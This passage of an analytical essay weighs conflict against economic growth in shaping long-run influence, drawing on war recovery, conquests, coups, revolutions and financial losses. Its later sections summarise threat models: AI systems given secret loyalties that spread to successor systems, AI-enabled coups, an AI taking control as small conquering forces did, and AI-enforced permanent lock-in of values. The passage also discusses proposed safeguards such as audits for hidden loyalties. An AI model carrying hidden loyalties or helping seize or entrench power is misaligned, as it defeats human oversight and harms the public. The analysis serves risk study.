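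Biddle tested the theory on three battles that ought to have favoured explanations based on numbers or technology, according to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of his book. In Operation Michael in 1918, German troops broke through a front that had barely moved for years. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, British forces failed to break out of Normandy despite a great superiority in tanks and aircraft. The third was the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. Biddle also used statistical tests and computer simulations, and the reviewer judged that his theory did better throughout than those based on numbers or technology. According to another review, *Military Power* (2005), he makes the more modest claim that the way armies use their forces matters as much as their size and technology.

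Two of those battles suggest how Beckley and Biddle could both be right. Germany broke through in March 1918 but lost the war in November. The British failed at Goodwood, but the Allies broke out of Normandy within weeks. Skill can decide a battle, but the side with more resources can survive its defeats and try again. By Maddison's estimates, Britain, France and the Russian Empire together produced about two and a half times as much as Germany in 1913, and the United States alone produced more than twice as much as Germany. Germany had allies too, but it could not replace its losses as its enemies could. The richer side has no time to use this advantage in a war that ends in days.

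Poorer sides sometimes win wars. *Deficiency of Disparity* discusses the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine as cases that broad measures such as GDP predict badly, and points to doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to project power. Japan beat Russia in 1905 with an economy about a third as large, partly because Russia had to supply its army along thousands of kilometres of railway. But none of these upsets gave the poorer side control of the richer one. Japan gained territory and a dominant position in Korea, while the Taliban regained Afghanistan and left the American economy untouched. Such victories are better evidence that a weaker side can protect its own share of influence than that it can take a stronger side's share.

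The record of wars also leaves out many cases in which the stronger state got its way with little or no fighting. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in 1940, and Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions under threat in 1938. States are more likely to fight when each thinks it has a chance, so the wars in these studies over-represent contests in which the two sides' resources did not make the outcome obvious. Estimates of decisiveness, the exponent in the contest formula, would therefore tend to be too low if they were based on these wars.

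### How quickly losers recover

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler coined the term "phoenix factor" for the recovery of defeated states. They projected the pre-war growth of countries that fought in the world wars and compared the projections with what those countries later produced. In *The War Ledger* (1980), they reported that losers made up their losses in less than two decades. By then, winners and losers alike were producing about as much as they would have without a war. If that holds generally, even a total war has little effect on long-run output.

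*Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), a later study of the most severe international and civil wars after 1920, supports part of this. All the belligerents eventually recovered their population losses. Economic recovery varied, and the most developed countries made the phoenix-like recoveries. Germany and Japan may therefore be poor guides to what defeat does to a country with less education and industry to rebuild from.

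*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It identifies 694 occasions since 1870 on which a war began on some country's soil, 225 of them in wars between states and the rest in civil wars, colonial wars and wars of independence. It matches the wars with economic records for 60 countries, although these cover only 220 of the places where fighting occurred. It then compares output in the years after each war began with the country's earlier trend.

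In a war of average intensity, with casualties equal to 2% of the local population, output falls to almost 10% below trend by the fourth year. It is still about 5% below in the eighth year and takes about 12 years to recover fully. Losers do worse than winners, but even winners suffer if the fighting is on their own territory. On average, output does not fall in countries that send troops abroad.

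For one of two equal blocs, a 10% fall in output would lower its share from 50% to about 47%, a shift of −0.1 in log-odds that would fade over the following decade. This is far smaller than the shift of −2.2 in the hypothetical war that cut a bloc from half of the world to a tenth. But damage varies enormously around the average. Among cases from wars between states, median casualties were 0.26% of the local population, while a few much worse wars raised the mean to 3.5%. Federle and colleagues treat the damage as roughly proportional to casualties, so their model implies that output fell by little more than 1% in the median case and that the worst wars did many times the average damage.

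The economists checked whether wars appear to reduce output only because struggling countries are more likely to start them. They found that rising inflation and slowing growth do tend to precede civil wars and similar wars, but not wars between states. When they kept only wars between states, and dropped six that governments had entered for short-term economic reasons, their estimates of war's effect on output hardly changed.

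The faster its rivals grow, the less a careful bloc should be reassured by a 12-year recovery. Today the rest of the world grows by perhaps two fifths in that time. If AI shortened doubling times to a year, the economy of a rival that escaped the fighting would double 12 times before a country recovering at the historical pace returned to its old trend. But machines might rebuild much faster than people have, so the historical figure may not apply.

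In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein found an even more striking recovery among Japanese cities. They wanted to know why economic activity concentrates in some places. One theory is that city growth is random, so a shock permanently changes a city's relative size. A second is that cities attract people because they are already large, so a big enough shock could cause permanent decline. A third is that some places have lasting advantages, such as a river, a coast or a plain, which should draw people back after a shock.

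Allied bombing in the Second World War devastated some Japanese cities and spared others, which allowed a test of whether city sizes reflect random growth or lasting advantages. Most of the bombed cities regained their relative size within about 15 years, a result that counts heavily against the theory of random growth and fits the theory of lasting advantages. Long-run data pointed the same way. Regional population densities in 1600 had a correlation of 0.76 with those in 1998, although Japan had gone from feudal farming to modern industry in between.

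Hiroshima's population took longer to recover than that of most bombed cities, returning to its pre-war trend only around 1975 in the data that Davis and Weinstein used. In *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found that the city's internal pattern of activity returned much sooner, within five years of the atomic bomb. They attribute this mainly to the benefits that people and firms get from being near one another. Their model also has a second possible outcome in which the centre never recovers, so the return may have depended on enough people expecting others to return. Some effects of bombing can also remain after a city recovers. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic outcomes that persisted for decades after the Tokyo firebombing.

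All this research on recovery tracks places, and a place can recover under a different owner. Federle and colleagues reasonably use present-day borders throughout, because changes of territory would otherwise distort their output figures. When Italy took Libya from the Ottoman Empire in 1911 and 1912, they count Libya as the site of the war. If Libyan output had recovered the next year, they would have recorded a mild war, even though the Ottomans had lost the territory for good. They place the most intense war in their data in modern Slovenia, where Italy and Austria-Hungary, a state that no longer exists, fought a series of very bloody battles in the First World War.

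Comparing defeat with peace also misses part of what a war decides. Organski and Kugler asked whether losers returned to where they would have been without a war, but the stakes of a war are the difference between losing and winning. Had Germany won in 1941, it might have controlled most of Europe's resources for decades. A loser can recover to where it would have been without a war and still have far less than if it had won.

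### Four countries from 1913 to 2008

Maddison's estimates let us compare an age of world wars with a more peaceful one. He adjusted output for price differences between countries. His last edition ends in 2008, and later researchers extended it as the Maddison Project. The table gives each country's share of world output and the change in the log-odds of that share.

| Country | Share in 1913 | Share in 1950 | Share in 2008 | Change in log-odds, 1913–1950 | Change in log-odds, 1950–2008 |
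|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Japan | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.7% | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| United States | 18.9% | 27.3% | 18.6% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| China | 8.8% | 4.6% | 17.5% | −0.7 | +1.5 |

The average absolute change across the four countries was 0.013 a year in both periods, which is what a growth gap of 1.3 percentage points would produce. These shares shifted no faster during two world wars, a depression and a long civil war in China than in the six decades that followed. China accounts for much of the later movement. Without it, the averages are 0.011 a year in the first period and 0.009 in the second.

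Japan's growth before and after the Second World War outweighed the effect of defeat on its share of world output. In Maddison's series, Japanese output fell by half between 1944 and 1945, but Japan's share was still slightly larger in 1950 than in 1913, because the economy had grown fast before the war and had already begun to recover. By 2008 the share had nearly doubled from its 1950 level.

Germany did not regain its old share of world output. Its share rose from 5.0% to 5.9% by 1973, then fell again as Asia grew. Yet German output per head, which fell from 69% of the American level in 1913 to 41% in 1950, had recovered to 72% by 1973. But over those sixty years the American population had more than doubled, while Germany's had grown by only about a fifth. Whether Germany recovered therefore depends on whether one measures income per head or share of world output.

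The table can't separate the effects of war from those of growth within each period. The American economy was already the world's largest in 1913 and would probably have gained on Europe without any war, so only part of its +0.5 should be attributed to conflict. China lost ground between 1913 and 1950 because of slow growth as well as invasion and civil war. Some growth after 1950 was recovery from wartime damage and should be subtracted from the wars' estimated effect. China has outgrown the rest of the world since 2008, so a later end year would make the peaceful period look more important.

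Output is also a poor measure of influence. The table assigns Germany 5.0% in 1950, but that output was split between West and East Germany, which belonged to opposing blocs. China's enormous gain in output after 1950 made it matter far more to the world, but a civil war had already decided which party would direct that growth.

### Wealth that came back under new management

Germany and Japan became rich again under institutions their wartime enemies had helped design. Japan lost Korea, Taiwan and its other conquests, and American officials drafted its post-war constitution, which renounces war. The Western Allies supervised the creation of the West German state and approved its constitution, while the Soviet Union built a communist state in the east. American troops are still in both countries, and neither country has nuclear weapons. The main victors gave themselves permanent seats on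 the United Nations Security Council, and neither Germany nor Japan has one.

How much influence the losers recovered depends on who counts as the loser. The Nazi leadership lost almost all its influence and regained none of it through later German growth, while most Germans ended up richer and freer than they had been under the Nazis. The phoenix factor is therefore reassuring for people who mainly want their descendants to prosper. But a bloc that cares about a particular set of values could lose nearly all its influence in a war even if its land and people thrived afterward.

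After Germany's defeat in 1918, the Allies took territory, limited its army and demanded payments, but they left it with its own government, and within 20 years it was strong enough to start another war. In 1945, by contrast, the victors occupied the whole country. Germany recovered economically both times, but the victors' terms determined whether it also regained control over how it used its wealth.

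Imposed governments do not always last. The Soviet-backed states of eastern Europe collapsed around 1989 without a war, after decades of falling behind the West economically. The government that the United States and its allies supported in Afghanistan for 20 years fell within weeks as they withdrew. The postwar political systems of West Germany and Japan probably lasted because most people there came to want them and because they coincided with rapid growth. So victory lets the winner change who holds power, but how long the change lasts depends partly on prosperity and consent. A victor with AI systems that could police a population cheaply might depend much less on either.

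Winning a war doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Britain and France were on the winning side of both world wars but lost most of their empires within two decades of the second. Maddison's figures put Britain's share of world output at 8.2% in 1913, 6.5% in 1950 and 2.8% in 2008. The wars weakened Britain's hold on its colonies, but slow relative growth reduced its influence further over decades when no country defeated it.

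### States that did not come back

Some states that lose wars are destroyed, leaving no later growth to measure. A Roman army destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and enslaved the survivors. Studies of postwar recovery can easily leave out such cases because researchers need a surviving country to follow.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) studies the states that have disappeared since 1816. About half of the countries on a map from that year no longer exist, and most of the states that died did so violently. Buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially at risk because each rival feared that the other would take them first. If half of a group disappears over roughly 190 years, the average risk is a little under 0.4% a year. That is well within the range in which conflict could matter more than growth over a long expansion.

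The share of influence lost was smaller than the share of states lost, because most of the states that disappeared were small. Many were German and Italian states, such as the Duchy of Parma, that Prussia and Piedmont absorbed in the nineteenth century, partly by war. These small states had little in common with a careful bloc that holds half of the world's resources. But size did not always protect a state. Austria-Hungary broke apart after losing the First World War.

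Violent state death has become rare since 1945. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored it within months. Such a norm might protect a careful bloc that falls behind, but if it depends on a powerful supporter, it may not restrain that supporter or survive the supporter's decline.

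In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman found that the post-war decline in conquest was less complete than scholars had thought. Attempts to take a whole country became very rare, but attempts to take part of one remained fairly common. States increasingly chose targets that were less likely to provoke a war, such as small areas with no civilians or garrison. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which began with an advance on the capital, was much more ambitious.

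On Earth, an uninhabited island or a strip of mountain adds almost nothing to a country's share of world output, but nearly all the resources in space lie in uninhabited, unguarded places. If states remain willing to seize empty territory when they expect little resistance, the post-war norm may give the least protection to the resources that matter most in the long run. Altman's cases are all on Earth, though, and states might defend a valuable asteroid much harder than a barren island.

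### Small forces that took lasting control

European conquests from the sixteenth century onwards are the strongest historical evidence that a few conflicts can matter more than existing resources. In Maddison's estimates for 1500, Spain produced under 2% of world output and Portugal about a quarter of 1%, yet both went on to control large parts of other continents.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three campaigns to argue that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized the Indian Ocean ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, taking Malacca with a little over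 a thousand men. Kokotajlo inferred that an AI system might not need an overwhelming technological lead to take control.

Disease is the most obvious alternative explanation for the American conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler who had just driven the Spanish from his capital. An epidemic had probably also killed an earlier Inca emperor, whose death set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Over the following century the indigenous population of the Americas may have fallen by 80% or more, though estimates vary widely. Kokotajlo pointed out in response that Afonso's opponents had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans and still lost.

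Local allies matter even more when judging who beat whom. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs, whose rule they hated, and several Andean peoples helped Pizarro for similar reasons. By number of soldiers, the siege of the Aztec capital was largely a war between Mexican peoples. Kokotajlo replied that winning allies was part of what the Spanish did well. That seems right, and a purely material account has the most trouble explaining why the Spanish ended up ruling both the Aztecs and the allies who had supplied most of the soldiers.

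The Asian conquests were shallower at first, as Afonso took ports and taxed trade but did not rule the large inland states. Portugal lost Hormuz in 1622 and Malacca in 1641, although it kept Goa until 1961. Britain later ruled nearly all of India with a mostly Indian army, then left in 1947. In the Americas, the Spanish crown lost most of its territory by the 1820s, but settlers' descendants kept their power, and most people there still speak Spanish or Portuguese and practise Christianity. Rule from Europe ended across most of both regions, but the replacement of populations and cultures in the Americas has not been reversed.

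By Philip Hoffman's figure, Europeans had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he explains their advantage by treating European politics as a tournament. For centuries, European rulers fought one another over territory and glory, spent heavily on war, relied on gunpowder weapons and copied each other's improvements. Constant fighting taught them how to make those weapons better. China invented gunpowder, but its rulers went through long periods without an equal rival and often faced nomadic horsemen, against whom early guns were less useful.

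On Hoffman's account, Europe's military lead came mainly from earlier conflict and political history, not from greater wealth. This counts against the view that growth settles most things. But it doesn't show that a small faction could conquer a modern bloc as the Spanish conquered the Aztecs and Incas, who had never seen horses, steel weapons or Europeans and had no chance to learn from their neighbours' defeats. Two blocs with spies, shared science and decades of warning are unlikely to be so unprepared, unless one acquires something the other has had no time to study.

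### What eight decades without a world war can show

No war on the scale of the two world wars has broken out since 1945. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that this long peace would not be surprising even if wars kept starting at the same average rate and varied in size as they always had. Many people take the peace as a sign that such large wars have become much less likely, but he estimated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to give clear statistical evidence of a change.

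The reason lies in how war sizes vary. Among the larger wars, Clauset found approximately this pattern:

chance that a war kills more than x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

A war ten times as deadly as another is only about 3.4 times as rare. Because wars become rarer so slowly as they get deadlier, the few largest account for most of the deaths. A typical decade contains none of these wars, so anyone who judged the danger from such a decade would greatly underestimate it.

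A simpler calculation supports the same warning. If great wars start at random and come once a century on average, the chance of none between 1945 and 2026 is about 44%. If they come once every 50 years, it is still 20%. The chance falls below 5% only if they come more often than once every 27 years. The record is evidence against a return to the frequency of the early twentieth century, but it can't rule out much lower rates that would still be dangerous.

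Clauset found no clear change in these data, which does not show that the risk has stayed the same. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used different statistical methods in *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020) and found signs that wars became less deadly, with 1950 as the most likely turning point. There are also non-statistical reasons to expect fewer great wars, such as fear of nuclear retaliation, but nuclear weapons would make a great war far more destructive if one came.

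Deaths are an imperfect guide to how much a war shifts influence. The war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s killed hundreds of thousands of people and left the border almost where it had been, while Pizarro began the transfer of an empire in an afternoon by capturing Atahualpa. For long-run influence, the important number is the yearly chance of a war that removes a major power's control over its own future. If that chance were 0.1%, the probability of going eighty-one years without such a war would be 92%; if it were 1%, the probability would be 44%. The absence of such a war over that period therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the two risks imply very different futures over a long expansion.

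## What coups and revolutions do to influence within a state

People inside a major power can also take control of its future. In a coup, members of a state's elite remove its ruler and take over the army, the tax revenue and the courts. The country's output and its share of world output may stay the same, but different people now decide how that output is used.

A coup can greatly increase one person's log-odds of influence within a state. If a general goes from 1% of the influence over his government to 90%, his log-odds rise by 6.8. A growth advantage of one percentage point a year would take about 680 years to produce the same rise.

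### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a dataset that Powell and Thyne still update. On the data page, Powell defines a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. A coup succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes foreign invasions and mass uprisings. It also excludes illegal efforts by rulers to stay in office, often called self-coups, although these might be the easiest route to total power for a ruler with advanced AI.

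The data in *coups and regimes* include 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates those 245 successes to between 1950 and 2024. Over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), that is about four attempts and two successes per hundred country-years. These totals may soon change, because Powell tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and expects substantial revisions.

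A 2% yearly chance of a successful coup is far higher than the risks of decisive war considered so far, but it is a poor estimate for a rich power. Eleven countries account for 31% of the attempts, and Bolivia alone had 23. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that no democracy had by then fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The states that lead in AI have therefore had far fewer coups than the average suggests, though that record comes from a time when every coup needed many people.

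Coups have become less common since the Cold War. *Powell-Thyne coup data (V2015.09.30)* records 474 attempts, about seven a year, with an average date around 1977. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen in the decade to 2010, half that rate. Coups then returned in parts of Africa, where soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023.

Plotters usually wait until they think they can win, so the success rate doesn't mean that any given faction has an even chance of seizing power. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another dataset, records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Successes make up 54% of attempted coups, but 41% if conspiracies are included. Many other plots probably left no record.

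### Why a small group can win

Plotters usually command a small part of the army. If 5% of the troops fought the other 95%, the ratio formula for contests would give the smaller group a 5% chance of winning at m = 1 and almost none at higher values of m. Coups succeed far more often than that because most of the army doesn't fight, but waits to see which side is winning and then joins it.

Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. Officers fear ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess which side the rest will take. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to make their control look complete and their victory inevitable, which explains why plotters want to seize the broadcasting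 station as well as the palace.

Suppose an officer gains one unit by joining a coup that succeeds and loses four by joining one that fails. If he stays loyal, he loses one unit when the coup succeeds and nothing when it fails. With p as the chance of success, he does better to join when

p − 4(1 − p) > −p, which means p > 2/3

The same army with the same weapons can make a coup succeed or fail, depending on what its officers expect. If they all think the plotters have an 80% chance, they join and the coup succeeds, but if they all think the chance is 40%, they stay loyal and it fails. Their opinions of the plotters don't affect the decision. A public announcement can be more effective than private persuasion because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work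 on common knowledge, which is information that everyone has and knows that everyone else has.

In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, secret police and interior ministry tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Between them they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from on top of a tank, and the evening news showed it. Officers hesitated, and the coup collapsed in three days. Singh devotes a chapter to the episode. The coup's failure is hard to explain if armed strength decides coups. Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's book, says this common assumption has little basis in fact.

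The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh stretches his coordination theory too far. In one of his cases, the plot failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination. Singh also counts the frequent failure of coups by lower ranks as evidence for his theory, but these coups might equally fail because lower ranks command fewer troops. Expectations clearly matter, but they have the most effect where officers have no strong loyalties.

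A small group that wins power by shaping expectations can lose it the same way. Bolivia's 11 successful coups all came between 1951 and the early 1980s, about three years apart on average, so most of the winners had little time to change the country permanently. A seizure of power shifts long-run influence much more if the winners rebuild the state around themselves. The Bolsheviks took the Russian capital in a couple of days in 1917, held the country through years of civil war, and ruled until 1991.

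### Families that recovered after a revolution

Revolutionaries often go further than coup plotters and try to remove a whole class from its privileged position. The Chinese Communists made one of the most determined attempts. They redistributed landlords' land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they closed schools and universities and persecuted people from formerly privileged families.

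*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses archival land records, censuses and a household survey to compare Chinese people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolution elite with those whose grandparents did not. The elite's advantage almost disappeared in the generation that grew up under the Communist and Cultural Revolutions, but it returned in the next. The elite's grandchildren earn 16% more than other people and have 11% more years of schooling. The paper finds evidence that families passed on skills and values, and that ties between relatives survived the revolutions.

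A 16% advantage is much smaller than the one landlords once had. A family whose income fell from five times the average to 1.16 times would have lost more than three quarters of its relative position. The survey also can't include families who were killed or who fled abroad for good. Above all, the grandchildren prospered under the party that had dispossessed their grandparents, and none of them recovered the old elite's power over the state.

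*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) studies slaveholding families after the American Civil War. Enslaved people had made up about half of the South's recorded wealth, and emancipation wiped out this wealth without compensating slaveholders. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and 75% at the 90th percentile.

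To isolate the effect of emancipation, the economists compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. They linked some families directly to the slaveholding records of the 1860 census. For a larger sample, they used surnames, since families with certain names owned many more slaves than their neighbours. They followed about 200,000 household heads to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940.

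Near the top of the wealth distribution, families with slaveholding surnames had up to about 14% less wealth in 1870 than families without such surnames that had been equally rich. The true loss for slaveholders was larger, because a surname is only a rough guide to who owned slaves. In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues report that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and that the grandsons had fully converged with their peers by 1940. The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so the finding about the sons relies on an estimate based on their occupations and where they lived.

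Marriage probably helped former slaveholding families recover. Sons tended to marry into other such families that had lost less, and those connections gave them access to new businesses. Planters also kept much of their power over the people they had enslaved, despite losing the war. Congress never carried out proposals to redistribute their land. Southern legislatures soon passed laws that restricted where freed people could work, and groups such as the Ku Klux Klan used terror to the same end.

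The comparison also leaves out losses that all white Southerners shared. By 1870, even those unlikely to have owned slaves had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the fathers' shortfall remained among sons in 1900 and a tenth among grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this persistence mainly to faster industrial growth in the North and weak Southern agriculture, so in this case unequal growth did more lasting harm to the losers' wealth than confiscation. But the slaveholders had fought to preserve slavery, and their defeat ended it permanently.

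Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, found that elite families in China also kept their position after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time. Japan's bombed cities, by contrast, regained their relative size. Chinese families more exposed to the destruction turned towards careers in the civil service and passed on the habit of studying for its examinations. In all three cases, the survivors had knowledge and connections that were useful to the new order.

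### Investors who lost everything

Financial assets are easier to seize than skills. *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2023 Summary Edition* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2023) records that investors lost everything after the communist revolutions in Russia and China, where markets reopened only in the early 1990s. The press release for an earlier edition (Credit Suisse, 2013) dates the losses to 1917 and 1949. The economists had just added both countries to their data to correct for *survivorship bias*, the error of judging how safe something is from only the cases that survived. Some foreign bondholders received compensation decades later, but by then it was worth about 1% of what they had lost.

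A bondholder who had spread money across the world did much better. By the 2013 edition's figures, the Russian default reduced the average return on world bonds by 0.10 percentage points a year over 113 years, and the Chinese default by 0.12. This is equivalent to losing about 10% of a worldwide portfolio in 1917 and 12% in 1949. In other years, bonds from the added countries (Russia, China and Austria) did slightly better than the rest, so including them lowered the average real return only from 1.75% to 1.70% a year. That would leave a global investor about 5% poorer after 113 years.

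The record for shares shows how long growth can take to undo such losses. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that a dollar invested in developed markets in 1900 grew to $28,402 by the end of 2025, while a dollar in emerging markets grew to $4,404. Since 1960, however, emerging markets have returned 10.9% a year against 9.6% for developed markets. These returns imply that the developed-market investment was worth about 14 times as much as the emerging-market one in 1960, and it was still worth about six times as much at the end of 2025.

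BloombergQuint's *Blame WWII, But Emerging Markets Have Underperformed Since 1900* attributes emerging markets' early losses to the Second World War and the Chinese revolution. Japanese shares, which the researchers class as emerging until 1967, lost 98% of their value between 1945 and 1949. Slower growth before the wars may explain part of the underperformance. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that a few political disasters can outweigh decades of growth for someone whose wealth is in the affected countries.

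Spreading wealth across states reduces the risk of losing everything without changing the average loss. Suppose each of ten states has a 20% chance of confiscating all private wealth over a century. Someone who keeps everything in one state has a 20% chance of ending with nothing. Someone who divides it equally among all ten still loses a fifth on average, but if the confiscations are independent, the chance of total loss is about one in ten million. A careful principal with modest aims could be much safer this way. The protection fails if revolutions spread from one state to the next, or if a single government comes to control all ten.

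### When rulers no longer need people

Dispossessed families in China and the American South recovered because the winners still needed people who could read, manage and trade. If AI systems did nearly all the work, human skills would earn little, and a family that lost its property might have no way to rebuild. Its connections would help only if they owned or controlled something.

People have also been able to resist rulers by withholding their labour, because rulers needed soldiers to shoot, officials to collect taxes and workers to run the power stations. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could end that dependence by letting a head of state replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but AI systems would do so only if somebody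 had designed them to.

The report also warns of secret loyalties, where someone inside an AI company might cause its systems to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If those systems later helped to build their successors, the loyalty could spread to systems used by armies and governments without their knowledge. A small group might even seize power without secret loyalties if it had exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. It could use the AI for planning, persuasion and technical work that would otherwise require the cooperation of thousands of skilled people.

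A smaller conspiracy is easier to keep secret. If each plotter has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.6% with 100 plotters and 77% with five. In Singh's theory, officers can stop a coup by expecting it to fail, but AI soldiers that always obeyed one commander would follow orders no matter who was likely to win. If they reliably obeyed the constitution instead, a plotter could not win them over by bluffing about the coup's chances.

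Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to the cruelty people will take part in. AI could remove that limit. He counts AI companies among those who might seize power. He wants democracies to build strong AI to resist autocracies, but to rule out using it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. Democracies that followed his advice would be restrained principals, accepting limits on their methods partly to protect themselves from their own leaders.

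Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including the company's own executives. Outside auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Companies would disclose what their AI can do and which rules it follows, and would give several independent bodies access to its most powerful abilities. Governments would require military AI to obey the law, buy it from more than one supplier, and prevent any one official from controlling too much of it.

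Some of these proposals conflict with other aims. Giving more organisations access to dangerous abilities makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it also gives more of them the chance to misuse those abilities. Government oversight may restrain a company's chief executive while adding to the power of a president who might want to stay in office illegally. An AI army that refuses unlawful orders needs some way of deciding what is lawful, and in a disputed election the plotters may control the court that decides. A rule against coups also does little to stop a leader who concentrates power gradually through legal means.

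Other objections concern how likely such a coup is. Software can't occupy a city, so plotters would need robots, control of existing weapons, or many willing humans. Armed forces usually adopt new systems slowly and keep people in command of them. A developer who can't make AI reliably follow instructions may also struggle to give it a precise and lasting secret loyalty. And a government whose own AI was about as good could use it to uncover the plot. These objections are strongest while AI progress is gradual and many parties have similar systems, and weaker if one group gets far ahead or if competition pushes armies to automate before they know how to check the systems they buy.

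### Whether a seizure could become permanent

Even a complete seizure of power has usually been temporary. Suppose a group with good values has a 1% chance of losing control each year, and a 4% chance of regaining it in each year that it is out. Over a long period it will be in power 80% of the time:

long-run fraction of time in power = chance of regaining power / (chance of losing it + chance of regaining it) = 4 / (1 + 4)

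If AI let rulers reduce the chance of being removed to zero, shifts in power through conflict that used to be reversible would become permanent, and the group's prospects would be far worse even if coups became no more frequent. With the same 1% chance of losing control each year, the group would have a 37% chance of still being in power after 100 years and a 0.7% chance after 500.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that this is technically possible. Rulers have so far died and their successors have wanted different things, while officials have reinterpreted ideologies or stopped believing in them. An AI system could preserve detailed values without ageing, and a regime could protect it by keeping redundant copies, as Shulman's probes would do with their instructions. In a new situation, the regime could ask the system how those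 values applied instead of relying on a later generation's reading of an old text.

Error correction can make accidental change extremely unlikely. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its instructions, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks, and at each check restores the version that at least two copies share. The chance that most of the copies are corrupted at any one check is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred million. This method would fail if every copy had the same fault or if the original instructions were flawed.

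Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main claim is that an AI-run institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A regime needs an average yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. With a 1% yearly risk, it has about a 0.004% chance of lasting even a thousand years.

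A coup in one country doesn't meet their condition, because other states could still defeat the new regime, outgrow it or help its opponents. The regime would also have to win over or dominate those states, perhaps through a lead in AI. It would probably be easiest to remove in its early years, while it still depended on foreign suppliers and on people who could refuse to work. Later threats might include a dispute between AI systems with different instructions, a natural disaster its planners hadn't foreseen, or an encounter with an alien civilisation. The rulers might also change their minds, if they had left themselves the power to do so.

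A pluralist society could use the same technology to protect itself. AI systems could enforce a constitution that stopped any faction from taking everything, or a treaty under which two blocs each kept half of the resources in space. Such a treaty could bind a faster-growing bloc even after it no longer needed the other's consent. The agreement could include amendment procedures that let people correct mistakes without giving anyone the power to abolish everyone else's share.

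## Whether a lead in a key technology lasts long enough to decide anything

A group that had seized one country would still face all the others, and a lead in technology is the most plausible way to overcome them. Such a lead decides long-run influence only if it is large and the leader uses it to gain control over its rivals before they catch up. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the closest any country has come to such a lead.

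### Four years with the only atomic bomb

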